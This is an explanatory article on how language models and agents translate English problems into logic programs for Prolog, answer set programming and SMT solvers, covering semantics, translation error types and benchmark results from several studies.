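# Language-model agents and logic programs: how the work is divided and where each part fails

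## Logic programs, solvers and language-model agents

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules in a formal language, from which a computer can derive conclusions. A solver is software that derives those conclusions or finds solutions to a formally described problem. Logic programming goes back to the 1970s, and people have used it for timetables, for planning and for decision support on the space shuttle. Since 2023 researchers have been connecting solvers to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Usually the model translates a problem from ordinary English into a logic program, and the solver works out what follows.

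A language model can handle almost any wording, but it can make mistakes in a long chain of deductions because nothing in it guarantees that each step follows from the one before. A solver applies its rules the same way every time, but it accepts only its own notation. It also has no access to the text the program was written from, so it can't check whether the program represents that text correctly.

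### Facts, rules and queries

Suppose a laboratory has this policy, and these people:

> Staff may enter the lab unless suspended. Ana and Ben are staff. Ben is suspended.

A logic program for it takes four lines:

```
staff(ana).
staff(ben).
suspended(ben).
may_enter(X) :- staff(X), not suspended(X).
```

The first three lines are facts, which assert something with no conditions. A fact consists of a predicate, which names a property or a relation, and one or more arguments in brackets, which are the things the predicate applies to. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on joining language models to solvers, gives an example with two arguments, `Age(Peter, 31)`, for "Peter's age is 31".

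The fourth line is a rule, in which `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part before `:-` is the head, or conclusion, and the part after it is the body, which holds the conditions. X is a variable that can stand for anyone. Variables begin with a capital letter, so the names Ana and Ben are in lower case in the program. The rule means that X may enter if X is staff and the program gives no way to show that X is suspended.

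A query is a statement that the solver tries to prove from the facts and rules. Take `may_enter(ana)`, the question whether Ana may enter. A solver that works backwards from the query goes through these steps:

1. No fact matches `may_enter(ana)`, but the head of the rule does if X is Ana. The solver now has to establish `staff(ana)` and `not suspended(ana)`.
2. `staff(ana)` is a fact, so the first condition holds.
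3. For `not suspended(ana)`, the solver tries to prove the opposite, `suspended(ana)`. The only fact about suspension concerns Ben, and no rule has `suspended` in its head. The attempt fails.
4. Because the attempt failed, the solver counts `not suspended(ana)` as true. Both conditions hold, and Ana may enter.

For Ben, `staff(ben)` is also a fact, but the solver can prove `suspended(ben)` because that is a fact in the program. So `not suspended(ben)` fails. No other rule leads to `may_enter`, so the answer is no.

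Ana has permission because the solver found no suspension; the program doesn't state that she is in good standing. Treating a statement as false because the solver cannot derive it is called negation as failure. It relies on the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. The Quintus Prolog manual, under *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"*, puts it as "anything that I do not know and cannot deduce is not true". This assumption is sensible for a register of suspensions, which is meant to be complete, but risky for a newspaper, which leaves out much that is true.

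The rule is written in the syntax of clingo, an answer set solver. Prolog programmers write the second condition as `\+ suspended(X)` because the international standard for Prolog includes `\+` but not the `not` operator, as Henderson (1999) explained in a newsgroup post.

### Prolog, answer set programming and SMT solvers

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, uses the backward search that settled Ana's and Ben's cases. It finds a fact or rule head that matches the query, replaces the query with the conditions in the rule's body, and repeats until only facts remain. When a search path fails, it returns to its last choice and tries the next option. Given the open query `may_enter(X)`, it tries Ana first, because Ana's fact comes first, and reports `X = ana`. If the user asks for more answers, it goes back, tries Ben, and fails. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*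 (Rader and Russo, 2025) classes Prolog among the languages that cannot express general rules with exceptions. This is true of Prolog's pure core, which has no negation, but working systems such as SWI-Prolog add negation as failure and can run the lab rule.

Answer set programming (ASP) does not start from a query. The solver looks for whole sets of statements that are consistent with the rules and in which some rule or fact supports every statement. Such a set is a stable model, or answer set, and a program may have none, one or many. The lab program has one:

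```
staff(ana) staff(ben) suspended(ben) may_enter(ana)
```

A set in which Ana, too, is suspended and may not enter breaks no rule, but it is not a stable model because nothing in the program supports her suspension. Lecturers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) teach this difference with a three-line program of the same shape. Prolog's answers match the stable model, while other sets that satisfy the rules contain unsupported statements.

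Clingo, the ASP solver that most research on language models uses, works in two steps, according to its developers' guide (Potassco, 2019). A grounder replaces the variables with the actual names in the program, and a second component then computes the answer sets. The user sees the heading "Answer: 1", the statements in that answer set, and the word SATISFIABLE, as in Potassco's *Getting started*.

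ASP comes into its own when a problem has many candidate solutions. Suppose the lab wants to decide who gets a key:

```
{ holds_key(X) : staff(X) }.
:- holds_key(X), not may_enter(X).
```

The first line is a choice rule. It lets any selection of staff hold a key, so nobody, Ana, Ben, or both may have one. The second line is a constraint, a rule with an empty head, which forbids every combination that satisfies its body. Here it forbids giving a key to anyone who may not enter. This removes the two possibilities that include Ben and leaves clingo with two stable models, one in which nobody has a key and one in which only Ana does.

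The same technique solves larger puzzles. Szeider (2026) applies it to a riddle in *ASP-Bench*, a collection of problems for testing systems that write ASP programs. The riddle is about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Alice calls Bob a knave. Bob claims that Alice and Charlie are either both knights or both knaves, and Charlie calls Alice a knight. A choice rule lets each of the three be a knight or not, which gives eight combinations. Eight constraints derived from the three statements eliminate every combination except the one in which Bob is the only knight.

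An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether a set of formulas in classical logic, with arithmetic, can all be true together. The usual choice is Microsoft's Z3. In a small example from *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the solver takes x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, over the whole numbers, and finds x = 2 and y = 1. A user adds constraints and requests a check. According to a Z3 tutorial at the University of Waterloo, the solver returns "sat" if it finds a solution, "unsat" if none is possible, and "unknown" if it cannot determine either.

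To test whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions, one adds the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and runs the solver. If it returns "unsat", no situation makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion follows. Lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University state this equivalence. A proof that Ana may enter needs an explicit formula stating that Ana is not suspended, because the text doesn't say so and classical logic leaves the question open.

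### Agents and tool calls

By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on what they return. A tool call is a short piece of output that gives a tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The software around the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *PrologMCP*, built a server that offers SWI-Prolog to agents in this way. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to AI systems, so any agent that follows the standard can use the server without custom code. For the lab, the exchange would take two calls. The agent first calls a tool named `consult_text` with the program as input. The server starts a Prolog session, loads the facts and the rule, and returns a session identifier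 and any error messages. The agent then calls `run_goal` with `may_enter(ben)` and receives a structured reply that gives the number of solutions as zero. The session stays open between calls, so an agent can inspect a single predicate, replace it and try again without resending the whole program.

Other designs give the agent more general tools. Szeider's agent has a running Python session with the clingo library loaded, plus one tool for saving the finished program. The model reasons, runs code and reads the output, repeating this as many times as it needs.

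### From text to answer

With or without a loop, these systems share a basic pipeline.

| Stage | What handles it | In the lab example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The user | The policy, and the question "May Ben enter?" |
| Program | The language model | The four lines, and the query `may_enter(ben)` |
| Solver | SWI-Prolog, clingo, Z3 or another | A search for a proof |
| Result | The solver | No solutions |
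| Answer | The model, or a fixed conversion rule | "No, Ben may not enter." |

Researchers often use the term autoformalization for translating text into a program. A faithful translation has exactly the same content as the text. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that sameness of meaning between English and a formal language is itself an informal notion, and no computer can check it directly. Practical systems check related properties instead, such as whether the program runs and whether its output matches an expected result.

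Much of the trouble comes from the gap between the two. If the model had dropped the exception and written `may_enter(X) :- staff(X).`, the program would have loaded, run and let Ben in. A fault that produces a wrong answer without an error message from the solver is called a silent error.

The last step is to put the solver's result into words. When the solver returns only yes or no, a fixed rule can do this. Pan and colleagues mention a harder case, a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, where the solver returns `{convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}` and this has to be turned into "the convertible is the oldest". For such cases they also tried a language model as the interpreter.

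If the result shows that the formulas contradict one another, or allow several solutions where the question expects one, the translation probably contains an error. The SatLM system can then abstain, meaning that it declines to answer.

Designers of these systems agree on how to divide the work. Mensfelt and colleagues write, "The model is responsible for formalization; the solver performs the deductive step." The model interprets language, which has no exact rules, and the solver does the inference, which follows exact rules. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) note in *LINC* that once the model stops deducing, its formal version has to capture every relevant piece of information in the text, and any omission can lead the solver to a wrong conclusion. The guarantee that Ye and colleagues give is limited in the same way. The solver's answer is correct with respect to the specification the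 model wrote, but that specification may not match the problem.

### The systems of 2023, and what changed

For most of the history of logic programming, people had to write the programs. The closest thing to automatic translation from English was controlled natural language, a restricted English with a formally defined grammar, which made translation reliable by limiting what people could type. Large language models accept unrestricted English, and in 2023 several groups built systems that use them to translate it into logic programs.

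They were reacting to chain-of-thought prompting, a popular technique in which the user has a model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The technique helped, but researchers kept finding answers that did not follow from the preceding steps. Solvers cannot make that mistake, but *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) stressed that they need strictly logical input and so could do little with ordinary text.

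In Yang and colleagues' system, [LLM]+ASP, the language model had a smaller role than in the other three systems. GPT-3 turned sentences into facts, and people wrote the rules in reusable modules for topics such as positions on a grid or events over time. GPT-3 was good at recognizing different wordings of the same fact. It turned both "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock" into `top_right("C", "D")`, although it could interpret the clock positions only after the researchers listed the meaning of each hour in the prompt.

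Ye and colleagues based SatLM on a division of problem solving into parsing the text, planning a route to the answer, and executing the plan. Earlier systems that had a model write Python code left execution to the computer, but the model still had to plan, and often did so badly. In SatLM the model only parses. Given the two equations in x and y, it would copy them down, and Z3 would plan and execute the solution.

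Logic-LM, from Pan and colleagues, matched the solver to the problem. It used a logic programming engine called Pyke for simple deductions, a constraint solver for ordering puzzles, Z3 for questions from the American law school admission test, and the theorem prover Prover9 for first-order logic, the classical logic of "all" and "some". LINC used only Prover9, which returned True, False or Uncertain for each conclusion. Since any one translation might be wrong, the model produced ten. LINC discarded those the prover could not read and took a majority vote among the rest.

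In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) call their own earlier systems one-shot translators, because the model wrote a program and the system had no way to correct it if it was flawed. The description also fits LINC and SatLM. It fits Logic-LM less well, because that system already had an optional module that returned the solver's error messages to the model and requested a corrected version. However, the module acted only on errors, so it did not revise programs that ran.

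In Ishay and Lee's newer system, clingo's output goes back to the model every time, and the model either rewrites the program or approves the result. This cycle of running a program, reading the solver's output and revising is called a repair loop. The system uses only general instructions and an optional short guide to ASP, with no hand-written rules or worked examples for particular kinds of task. That became possible partly because the models improved. Many are now reasoning models, trained to write a long working-out before they answer, and Ishay and Lee find that recent models can write ASP with relatively little guidance, probably because their training data included enough of it. The model now also decides when to stop, and approving a wrong result is called a false accept.

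Agents appear to do much better than one-shot systems. In an earlier evaluation that Szeider cites, ChatGPT-3.5 had a single attempt at each of 21 graph problems and wrote flawed programs for 17 of them. Szeider's own agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved all 128 problems in ASP-Bench in every run, and on the hard versions it executed code 7.7 times on average before settling on a program. The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because Szeider created the problems with the help of a coding agent running on the same model and refined the solving agent's instructions on a few of the easy problems.

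## Turning text into facts and rules

To turn a text into a logic program, a language model has to name the things in the text, choose predicates that relate them, and write facts, rules and a query in those terms. Current agents usually do all of this at once. GPT-3 could not do so reliably, so *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* (Ishay, Yang and Lee, 2023) divided the work into three stages, which produced constants, predicates and rules in turn.

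### A puzzle in three stages

Each prompt in the pipeline gave GPT-3 general instructions, one or two solved examples and the new puzzle. In one example, Bonita, Yvette and Tabitha have each made one item at a furniture shop. The prices are $225, $275 and $325, and the woods are ash, poplar and sandalwood. Four clues connect the makers, prices and woods, including that Bonita's item costs $325 and that the poplar item costs more than Yvette's.

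In the first stage, GPT-3 lists the constants, which are the names of particular things, and sorts them into categories such as employee and price. A price of $225 has to be written as the integer 225, or the solver can't do arithmetic with it. In one test puzzle, GPT-3 left "181 points" as text, so the solver had no number to work with.

Some constants do not appear in the text. When the researchers described Sudoku to the pipeline, GPT-3 numbered the rows and columns from 1 to 9. It then wrote a rule that found a cell's 3×3 box by dividing the row and column numbers by 3 and dropping the remainder, which works only if the numbering starts at 0. The program was correct after the researchers changed an example in the prompt to start numbering at 0.

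The second stage produces the predicates. The furniture puzzle needs only one, `match(E,P,W)`, which links an employee, a price and a wood. The choice of predicates limits what the program can express later. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three translations of "Every student passed some exam". The first uses a predicate that links a student to an exam, the second uses a single predicate meaning "passed some exam", and the third includes the student's grade. All three are correct, but the second cannot record which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent grades. The best choice depends on what else the program must cover.

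The third stage has two prompts. With the first, GPT-3 writes the facts and a choice rule that allows every combination. With the second, it writes constraints that encode the clues. In shortened form, part of the result is:

```
employee(bonita; yvette; tabitha).
price(225; 275; 325).
wood(ash; poplar; sandalwood).
{ match(E,P,W) : price(P), wood(W) } = 1 :- employee(E).
P = 325 :- match(bonita,P,W).
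P1 > P2 :- match(E1,P1,poplar), match(yvette,P2,W2).
```

The semicolons are shorthand for several facts, a notation called pooling. The choice rule gives each employee exactly one price and one wood, which allows 729 combinations. A further constraint, that no two items share a price or a wood, cuts these to 36. The last two lines encode the first two clues. Clingo treats a comparison in the head of a rule as a test, so it discards any combination in which Bonita's item has a price other than 325. All four clues together leave one stable model, in which Bonita made the $325 poplar item, Yvette the $275 sandalwood one and Tabitha the $225 ash one.

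A grid puzzle needs no separate query because the stable model is the whole answer. A yes-or-no question does need one, and the language model has to choose between two kinds of negation when writing it. In ASP, `not` means that nothing in the program supports a statement, while a minus sign, known as strong negation, means that the statement is definitely false. In an example from *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), the question is whether a creature called Wren is not metallic, given a rule that creatures of its kind are not. The right query is `-metallic(wren)`, because `not metallic(wren)` would return yes even if the text never mentioned metal.

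On 100 test puzzles, Ishay and colleagues got correct results for 81% with GPT-3 and 92% with GPT-4. Without a solver or examples, the two models solved 2% and 21%. The dataset supplied the constants, so the models only had to format them. Most of the mistakes came in later steps. Of GPT-3's 21 mistakes, 13 were constraints that ran but misstated a clue.

### Writing part of a program or all of it

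A model's task depends heavily on how much of the program already exists. In the [LLM]+ASP system of 2023, people had written the rules and fixed the predicates, and GPT-3 only extracted facts. An extraction mistake affects only the case that the fact describes, but when a model also writes the rules, one faulty rule can cause wrong answers to every question that depends on it.

Brunello and colleagues similarly distinguish choosing the vocabulary from translating with a given vocabulary. They conclude that the strongest reasoning models translate well when given the vocabulary, but they know of no study that directly scores the vocabulary. Most researchers treat the two tasks as one, which may explain why some report strong translation and others poor. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) proposes a benchmark that separates the tasks, and finds that GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini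 score well because they understand the sentences, rather than by matching surface patterns or recalling memorised pairs.

Many real tasks supply some predicates and leave the model to invent others. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog that programmers use to analyse code and networks. Each of the 136 tasks gave the model a question and the names and argument types of the input and output relations. The model had to invent any helper predicates, and 59 of the reference programs contain at least one. Six current models and model settings, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had one attempt at each task, and the best score was 75.7%. Adding an example of input and output raised scores by about six points, while English descriptions of the relations added little.

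Most of the failed programs never ran. Soufflé, the Datalog engine in the study, requires every predicate to be declared with its argument types, and the models often failed to declare predicates they had invented or gave them inconsistent types. Li and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding the missing declarations without changing the rules.

### The kinds of error

Olausson and colleagues sorted the failures of LINC, their 2023 system, into three classes. In the first, the formulas left out something implicit in the text. For example, a premise about people who read books could not be applied to Harry because no formula specified that Harry is a person. In the second, the text contained the information, but the choice of predicate kept the prover from using it. GPT-4 used a single predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician`, for Heinrich Schmidt, so the prover could not derive that Schmidt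 was German. The third class was syntax errors, which affected 38% of StarCoderPlus's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's.

The translations in LINC left information out far more often than they added anything false. On FOLIO, a set of problems written partly by experts, LINC with GPT-4 answered "Uncertain" 57% of the time, against 41% for the same model reasoning step by step in English. Some errors were due to the test, since Olausson and colleagues judged that 16 of the 21 problems both methods got wrong were ambiguous or faulty.

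Later studies allow errors to be classified more finely. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the formal language, so the solver rejects the program. In ASP, for example, models often combine the two negations into expressions like `-not metallic(wren)`, which clingo does not accept.

A program with a wrong operator may still run. One clue in the 2023 puzzles stated that the $35,000 structure is 15 square feet smaller than the $29,000 home. GPT-3 wrote `S1=S2+15` instead of `S1=S2-15`, which made the smaller building the larger one.

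Predicate names have to stay the same throughout a program. If a model writes the fact `suspended(ben)` in the lab program but gives the rule the condition `not is_suspended(X)`, the solver treats the two as unrelated predicates. Nothing supports `is_suspended(ben)`, so the program lets Ben in. Each symbol also has to take the same number of arguments everywhere. LINC's most common syntax error was breaking this requirement, as when `Summer` takes one argument as a property of a date and none as a thing that Alex loves.

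A missing constraint lets through answers that the text rules out. Ishay and Lee print a complete example, a puzzle about six houses, each with its own house type, occupation and so on. The model wrote this choice rule:

```
{ works_as(H,O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).
```

The first rule places every occupation in exactly one house, but it allows one house to have several occupations and another to have none. Clingo returned an answer in which the person in house 1 was both an architect and a lawyer, and house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin. After the model received this answer, it added the missing second rule, which gives each house exactly one occupation, and the equivalent rule for every other category.

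The last kind of error concerns the scope of words such as "every" and "some". "Every student passed some exam" normally means that each student passed at least one, and not necessarily the same one:

```
{ passed(S,E) : exam(E) } >= 1 :- student(S).
```

A model could instead write a program that picks one exam and has everybody pass it:

```
{ chosen(E) : exam(E) } = 1.
passed(S,E) :- student(S), chosen(E).
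```

From the second version the solver will derive that any two students have an exam in common, which the sentence does not imply. Brunello and colleagues note that researchers consider this the hardest part of first-order logic for models to get right, and that a popular score for comparing formulas does not account for it.

### One system for many tasks, with and without a guide

Ishay and Lee built their repair-loop system to handle very different problems with the same instructions and an optional guide to ASP. Clingo runs each program for up to 80 seconds, and the model can revise it up to ten times. After the model approves a result, a model given a separate prompt translates the answer set into plain English.

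The system was tested with five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. All but DeepSeek V3 are reasoning models. The 1,000 test problems came from six benchmarks. ZebraLogic supplied 100 hard grid puzzles, and Ishay and Lee built 100 more in sizes from 4×4 to 12×12. SudokuBench supplied 100 Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules. Mystery Blocksworld supplied 100 problems about planning a sequence of moves, with the usual wording disguised. The other 600 problems, from MultiLogicNMR and BoardgameQA, involve default rules, exceptions and conflicts between rules.

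To test the guides, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite chapters of the clingo manual as a reference of about 22,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. From this they made a 2,600-token guide covering only the common constructs. The accuracy figures below are averages over all five models on the four puzzle and planning benchmarks. The error counts cover only the four reasoning models on the new grid puzzles.

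| Guide | Average accuracy | Syntax errors | Missing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 84 | 46 |
| 22,000 tokens | 70.0% | 41 | 66 |
| 2,600 tokens | 73.1% | 16 | 32 |

The syntax errors here are misused operators and faulty pooling. (The paper's text gives the figure of 41, but its detailed table adds up to 40.) Both guides reduced these errors, the short one more than the long one. Missing constraints, which have nothing to do with knowledge of ASP, became more common with the long guide. Ishay and Lee attribute this to "context rot", the tendency of models to overlook details in long prompts.

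That explanation fits some of the models better than others. Most of the increase came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 14 missing constraints to 31 with the long guide. The count for o4-mini stayed at 19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 3 to none. The short guide's lead in accuracy also varies by task. The two guides scored almost the same on the ZebraLogic puzzles (88.6% and 88.5%), and neither made a real difference on Sudoku. The lead comes from the larger grid puzzles (71.3% against 61.6%) and, to a lesser extent, from Mystery Blocksworld.

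On Mystery Blocksworld the short guide raised accuracy from 53.2% to 72.6%, but it may have given too much help, because it ends with a complete ASP program for Blocks World, the block-stacking problem that this benchmark disguises. The program uses clingo's incremental mode, which looks for a plan of one step, then two, and so on. Without a guide the models never used this mode where it would have helped. With the short guide o4-mini used it 76% of the time and DeepSeek R1 94%; with the long guide they used it 22% and 0% of the time. The models could apply a technique once they had a prominent example of it, but the test is a weaker measure of how well they plan in ASP from general instructions.

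### Which formal language to aim for

The same problem can often go into several formal languages, and some may suit a language model better than others. Mensfelt and colleagues argue for Prolog on the ground that its rules follow the wording of English ones: "if X is kind then X is nice" becomes `nice(X) :- kind(X).`

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, tested this with seven models of about 8 to 671 billion parameters. The models translated short deduction problems into ASP, the rule language of the Pyke engine, standard first-order logic notation, and the first-order notation of the Python toolkit NLTK. They saw one solved example and had no chance to correct errors. Standard first-order notation had the highest average at 65.3%, followed by NLTK's at 60.4%, ASP at 53.9% and Pyke at 45.8%. ASP's rules have the same form as Prolog's, so their resemblance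 to English was evidently not enough to put ASP ahead.

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Llama-8B scored 6.8% in ASP and 54.9% in NLTK's notation. DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to write out its reasoning, did best in ASP, scoring 88.8% against 85.5% in standard first-order logic. That gap is within the margin of error, as is much of the difference between the two first-order notations. The ranking therefore doesn't show which language to choose for a strong model.

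The way the example in the prompt is written can matter more than which logic language the model writes in. In their earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Beiser and Penz changed the example's presentation but kept its logic the same. When its predicates had names like `p1` and `p2`, the model solved 42.4% of the problems in the ProntoQA dataset through ASP. With meaningful names, code formatting and comments that repeated the English sentences, it solved 95.6%. With Pyke, the same changes raised the score from 41.6% to 91.0%. The two languages' scores never differed by more than 13 points for the same style of example.

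Ishay and Lee also compared ASP with SMT, using the same system and no guide for either. SMT scored higher on both sets of grid puzzles (84.0% against 75.2%, and 72.2% against 56.2%) and on Mystery Blocksworld (60.6% against 53.2%), and the two tied on Sudoku. ASP scored much higher on default rules and exceptions because of differences in the solvers' logic. With the short guide, ASP beat the scores SMT got without a guide on the ZebraLogic puzzles and Mystery Blocksworld, and came within a point of them on the larger grid puzzles.

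### Have models seen too little ASP?

Ishay and Lee think SMT leads because models were probably trained on much more SMT code than ASP code, since people commonly use Z3 through Python. Beiser and colleagues hypothesize that training data explains their results too. Neither group counted how much of each language the models had seen, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that models make errors in logic programs because they have rarely seen the language. Ishay and Lee report operator errors such as using `abs`, Python's function for absolute value, where clingo's syntax is `|X-Y|`. Models make similar errors in TLA+, another rarely seen language, which is used to specify how software should behave. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) found that models produced valid syntax in at most 26.6% of attempts. Some of the faulty files contained symbols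 from other languages or stray Markdown formatting. The best-performing models were small, such as an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, so the figure may not apply to the strongest models.

In Ishay and Lee's experiments, giving models a guide to ASP made almost no difference on default rules and exceptions. The five models averaged 92.9% and 84.3% on MultiLogicNMR's two question types without a guide, and 90.5% and 81.0% with the short one. They already knew how to write a rule with an exception, but lacked practice with pooling, clingo's operators and planning.

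*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) reports a harder test. The facts describing the images or videos and the questions about them already existed, and the model had to write all the rules for answering. It started from an empty file with no introduction to ASP, and had an hour, some training examples and access to clingo. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.8% and 98.8% on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, where a handwritten program scores 77.5%.

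None of the final programs from these three models or GPT-5 had syntax errors. The models could check their syntax as they worked, so their first drafts may have had errors. But Higuera Ruiz and colleagues also gave them handwritten ASP programs from other benchmarks to read. This changed the scores of the three leading models by at most 3.4 points and lowered GPT-5's by 3 to 19 points, so these models no longer needed more examples of ASP. Only 7 of the 19 programs by Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, could be parsed.

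GPT-5 scored only 41.8% on GQA because its rules derived no answer for most questions. It wrote 65 rules, while Opus wrote 343. Lack of exposure to ASP can't easily explain the shortfall, since the rules GPT-5 did write were valid.

Results on DatalogBench were similar. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that could run their programs and read the errors, wrote almost no programs that Soufflé rejected, and the better of them solved 86.8% of the tasks. Their remaining errors were mostly in meaning and were concentrated in recursive tasks, where a predicate depends on itself. For example, a place is reachable if it is one step from another reachable place.

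## What the solver guarantees and where it stops

When a solver returns a conclusion, that conclusion follows from the program as written, under the semantics of the program's language. The semantics is the set of definitions that determines what a program implies, and Prolog, answer set programming and classical logic each have their own. The solver does not guarantee that the program matches the text. If the program omits the exception to the lab rule and the solver concludes that Ben may enter, the derivation is still correct because the faulty rule implies that conclusion.

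Within those limits the guarantee is valuable, because language models are unreliable at working out what a program implies. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) had models compute the answer sets of ASP programs without a solver. On average, the models got the answer exactly right for 23.2% of synthetic programs and 8.6% of real-world ones. The real-world programs were no longer than the synthetic ones but had more complex logical structures, such as constraints. Current models would probably score higher. Clingo's answers are correct for every program it finishes, although it can't finish some programs.

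### The lab rule under three semantics

Prolog and ASP both let Ana into the lab, because neither can derive her suspension, and both keep Ben out.

In classical logic the rule becomes a formula: for every x, if x is staff and x is not suspended, then x may enter. To test whether Ana may enter, one adds the statement that she may not and runs Z3. It returns "sat", because the formulas all hold in a situation where Ana is suspended. Adding the opposite statement, that she may enter, also gives "sat". Neither answer follows from the formulas, so the verdict is "unknown". (This is not Z3's own "unknown", since Z3 settled both checks.)

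The verdict on Ben is also "unknown", which is more surprising. The formula gives a condition that lets staff enter but none that bars them, so Ben could still be allowed in on some other ground.

| Semantics | May Ana enter? | May Ben enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog | Yes | No |
| ASP | Yes | No |
| Classical logic | Unknown | Unknown |

Z3 gives the same answers as the other two if the program includes what they assume. It needs three more formulas:

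- A person is suspended exactly when that person is Ben.
- A person may enter exactly when that person is staff and not suspended.
- Ana and Ben are different people.

Classical logic allows two names to refer to the same person, whereas Prolog and ASP treat different names as different things.

Adding a fact also has different effects in the three languages. If the lab suspends Ana, a programmer adds `suspended(ana).` to the Prolog or ASP program, and it no longer follows that she may enter. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. In the longer list of formulas, Ana's suspension would contradict the statement that only Ben is suspended, so the programmer has to rewrite that statement.

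### Programs with more than one stable model

Prolog and ASP agree on the lab program, but they part ways on this one, in which each of two people is on call unless the other is:

```
on_call(ana) :- not on_call(ben).
on_call(ben) :- not on_call(ana).
```

Prolog never answers the query `on_call(ana)` because proving it requires checking whether Ben is on call, which requires checking whether Ana is, and so on. Under ASP, the program has two stable models, one with Ana on call and one with Ben.

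The definition of a stable model, from the logicians Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, shows why. For ordinary rules like these, it amounts to a test on any candidate set of statements:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not a` where `a` is in the candidate set.
2. Delete the `not` conditions from the rules that remain.
3. Find the smallest set of statements that satisfies what is left. If it is the same as the candidate set, the candidate is a stable model.

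If only Ana is on call in the candidate, Ben's rule is deleted because it requires that Ana is not on call. Ana's rule loses its condition and becomes the fact `on_call(ana)`. The smallest set that satisfies this fact contains only `on_call(ana)`, which matches the candidate, so the candidate is a stable model. By symmetry, so is the candidate with only Ben. If the candidate is empty, both rules become facts and the smallest set contains both people. If the candidate contains both people, both rules are deleted and the smallest set is empty. Neither set matches its candidate, so the program has exactly two stable models.

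When a program has several stable models, a statement can follow from it in two senses. Skeptical inference accepts a statement if it is true in all stable models, and credulous inference accepts it if it is true in at least one. Here `on_call(ana)` is a credulous conclusion but not a skeptical one. If the program also had the rule `covered :- on_call(X).`, `covered` would be a skeptical conclusion, since someone is on call in both models.

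*MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) illustrates the choice between skeptical and credulous inference with a patient, John. He has chest pain, which usually indicates acid reflux. The doctor then learns that he is also short of breath, and the two symptoms together usually indicate a heart attack. If either rule can override the other, there are two sets of plausible conclusions. Skeptical inference withdraws the diagnosis of acid reflux, while credulous inference keeps both diagnoses open. Xiu and Liu recommend skeptical inference where certainty matters, as in law, and credulous inference for exploring possibilities.

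In default logic, a close relative of ASP, n default rules can produce from 0 to 2ⁿ sets of conclusions, according to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010). So a system that reads only the first stable model clingo prints can mistake a credulous conclusion, which holds in at least one stable model, for a skeptical one, which holds in all of them. To check a skeptical conclusion, one can add a constraint that forbids it, such as `:- on_call(ana).`, and run clingo again. If clingo still finds a stable model, the conclusion is not skeptical.

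### Default rules and grid puzzles: ASP against SMT

The difference in semantics has a large effect on test scores. Ishay and Lee ran their repair-loop system with ASP and with SMT, giving the five models no guide to either language. These are the average scores on three of their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical questions | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous questions | 84.3% | 35.0% |
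| Larger grid puzzles | 56.2% | 72.2% |

Xiu and Liu's MultiLogicNMR consists of default rules such as "If someone is not gorgeous, then he is grieving, unless he is huge." Each answer is true, false or unknown, so guessing would score about 33%. Models using SMT did hardly better, but the same models scored 59.0% and 52.9% without a solver. The SMT programs returned "unknown" for 94.5% of the skeptical questions, although it is the right answer to only a third of them. This is the same result as for Ana. The text doesn't say that the person isn't huge, so nothing follows in classical logic.

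The way the test was built favours ASP. Xiu and Liu generated the default rules in a formal notation, converted them to ASP, and used clingo to compute the correct answers. Templates then turned each ASP rule into one English sentence, so translating the English into ASP reverses that step. Rules and exceptions in ordinary prose would not translate into ASP as directly.

SMT can also handle defaults. The longer list of formulas for the lab does so, and a known method translates ASP programs in general into classical formulas whose models are exactly the answer sets. Writing such formulas takes more work and knowledge, and the language models rarely did it unprompted. On BoardgameQA, where some rules take priority over others, o4-mini scored 80.0% with SMT, while the other four language models scored between 49.5% and 64.0%. ASP averaged 82.1%.

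The grid puzzles don't require default reasoning. Their clues contain everything needed to solve them, so classical logic and ASP give the same answer, and the score depends on how well the model writes the language.

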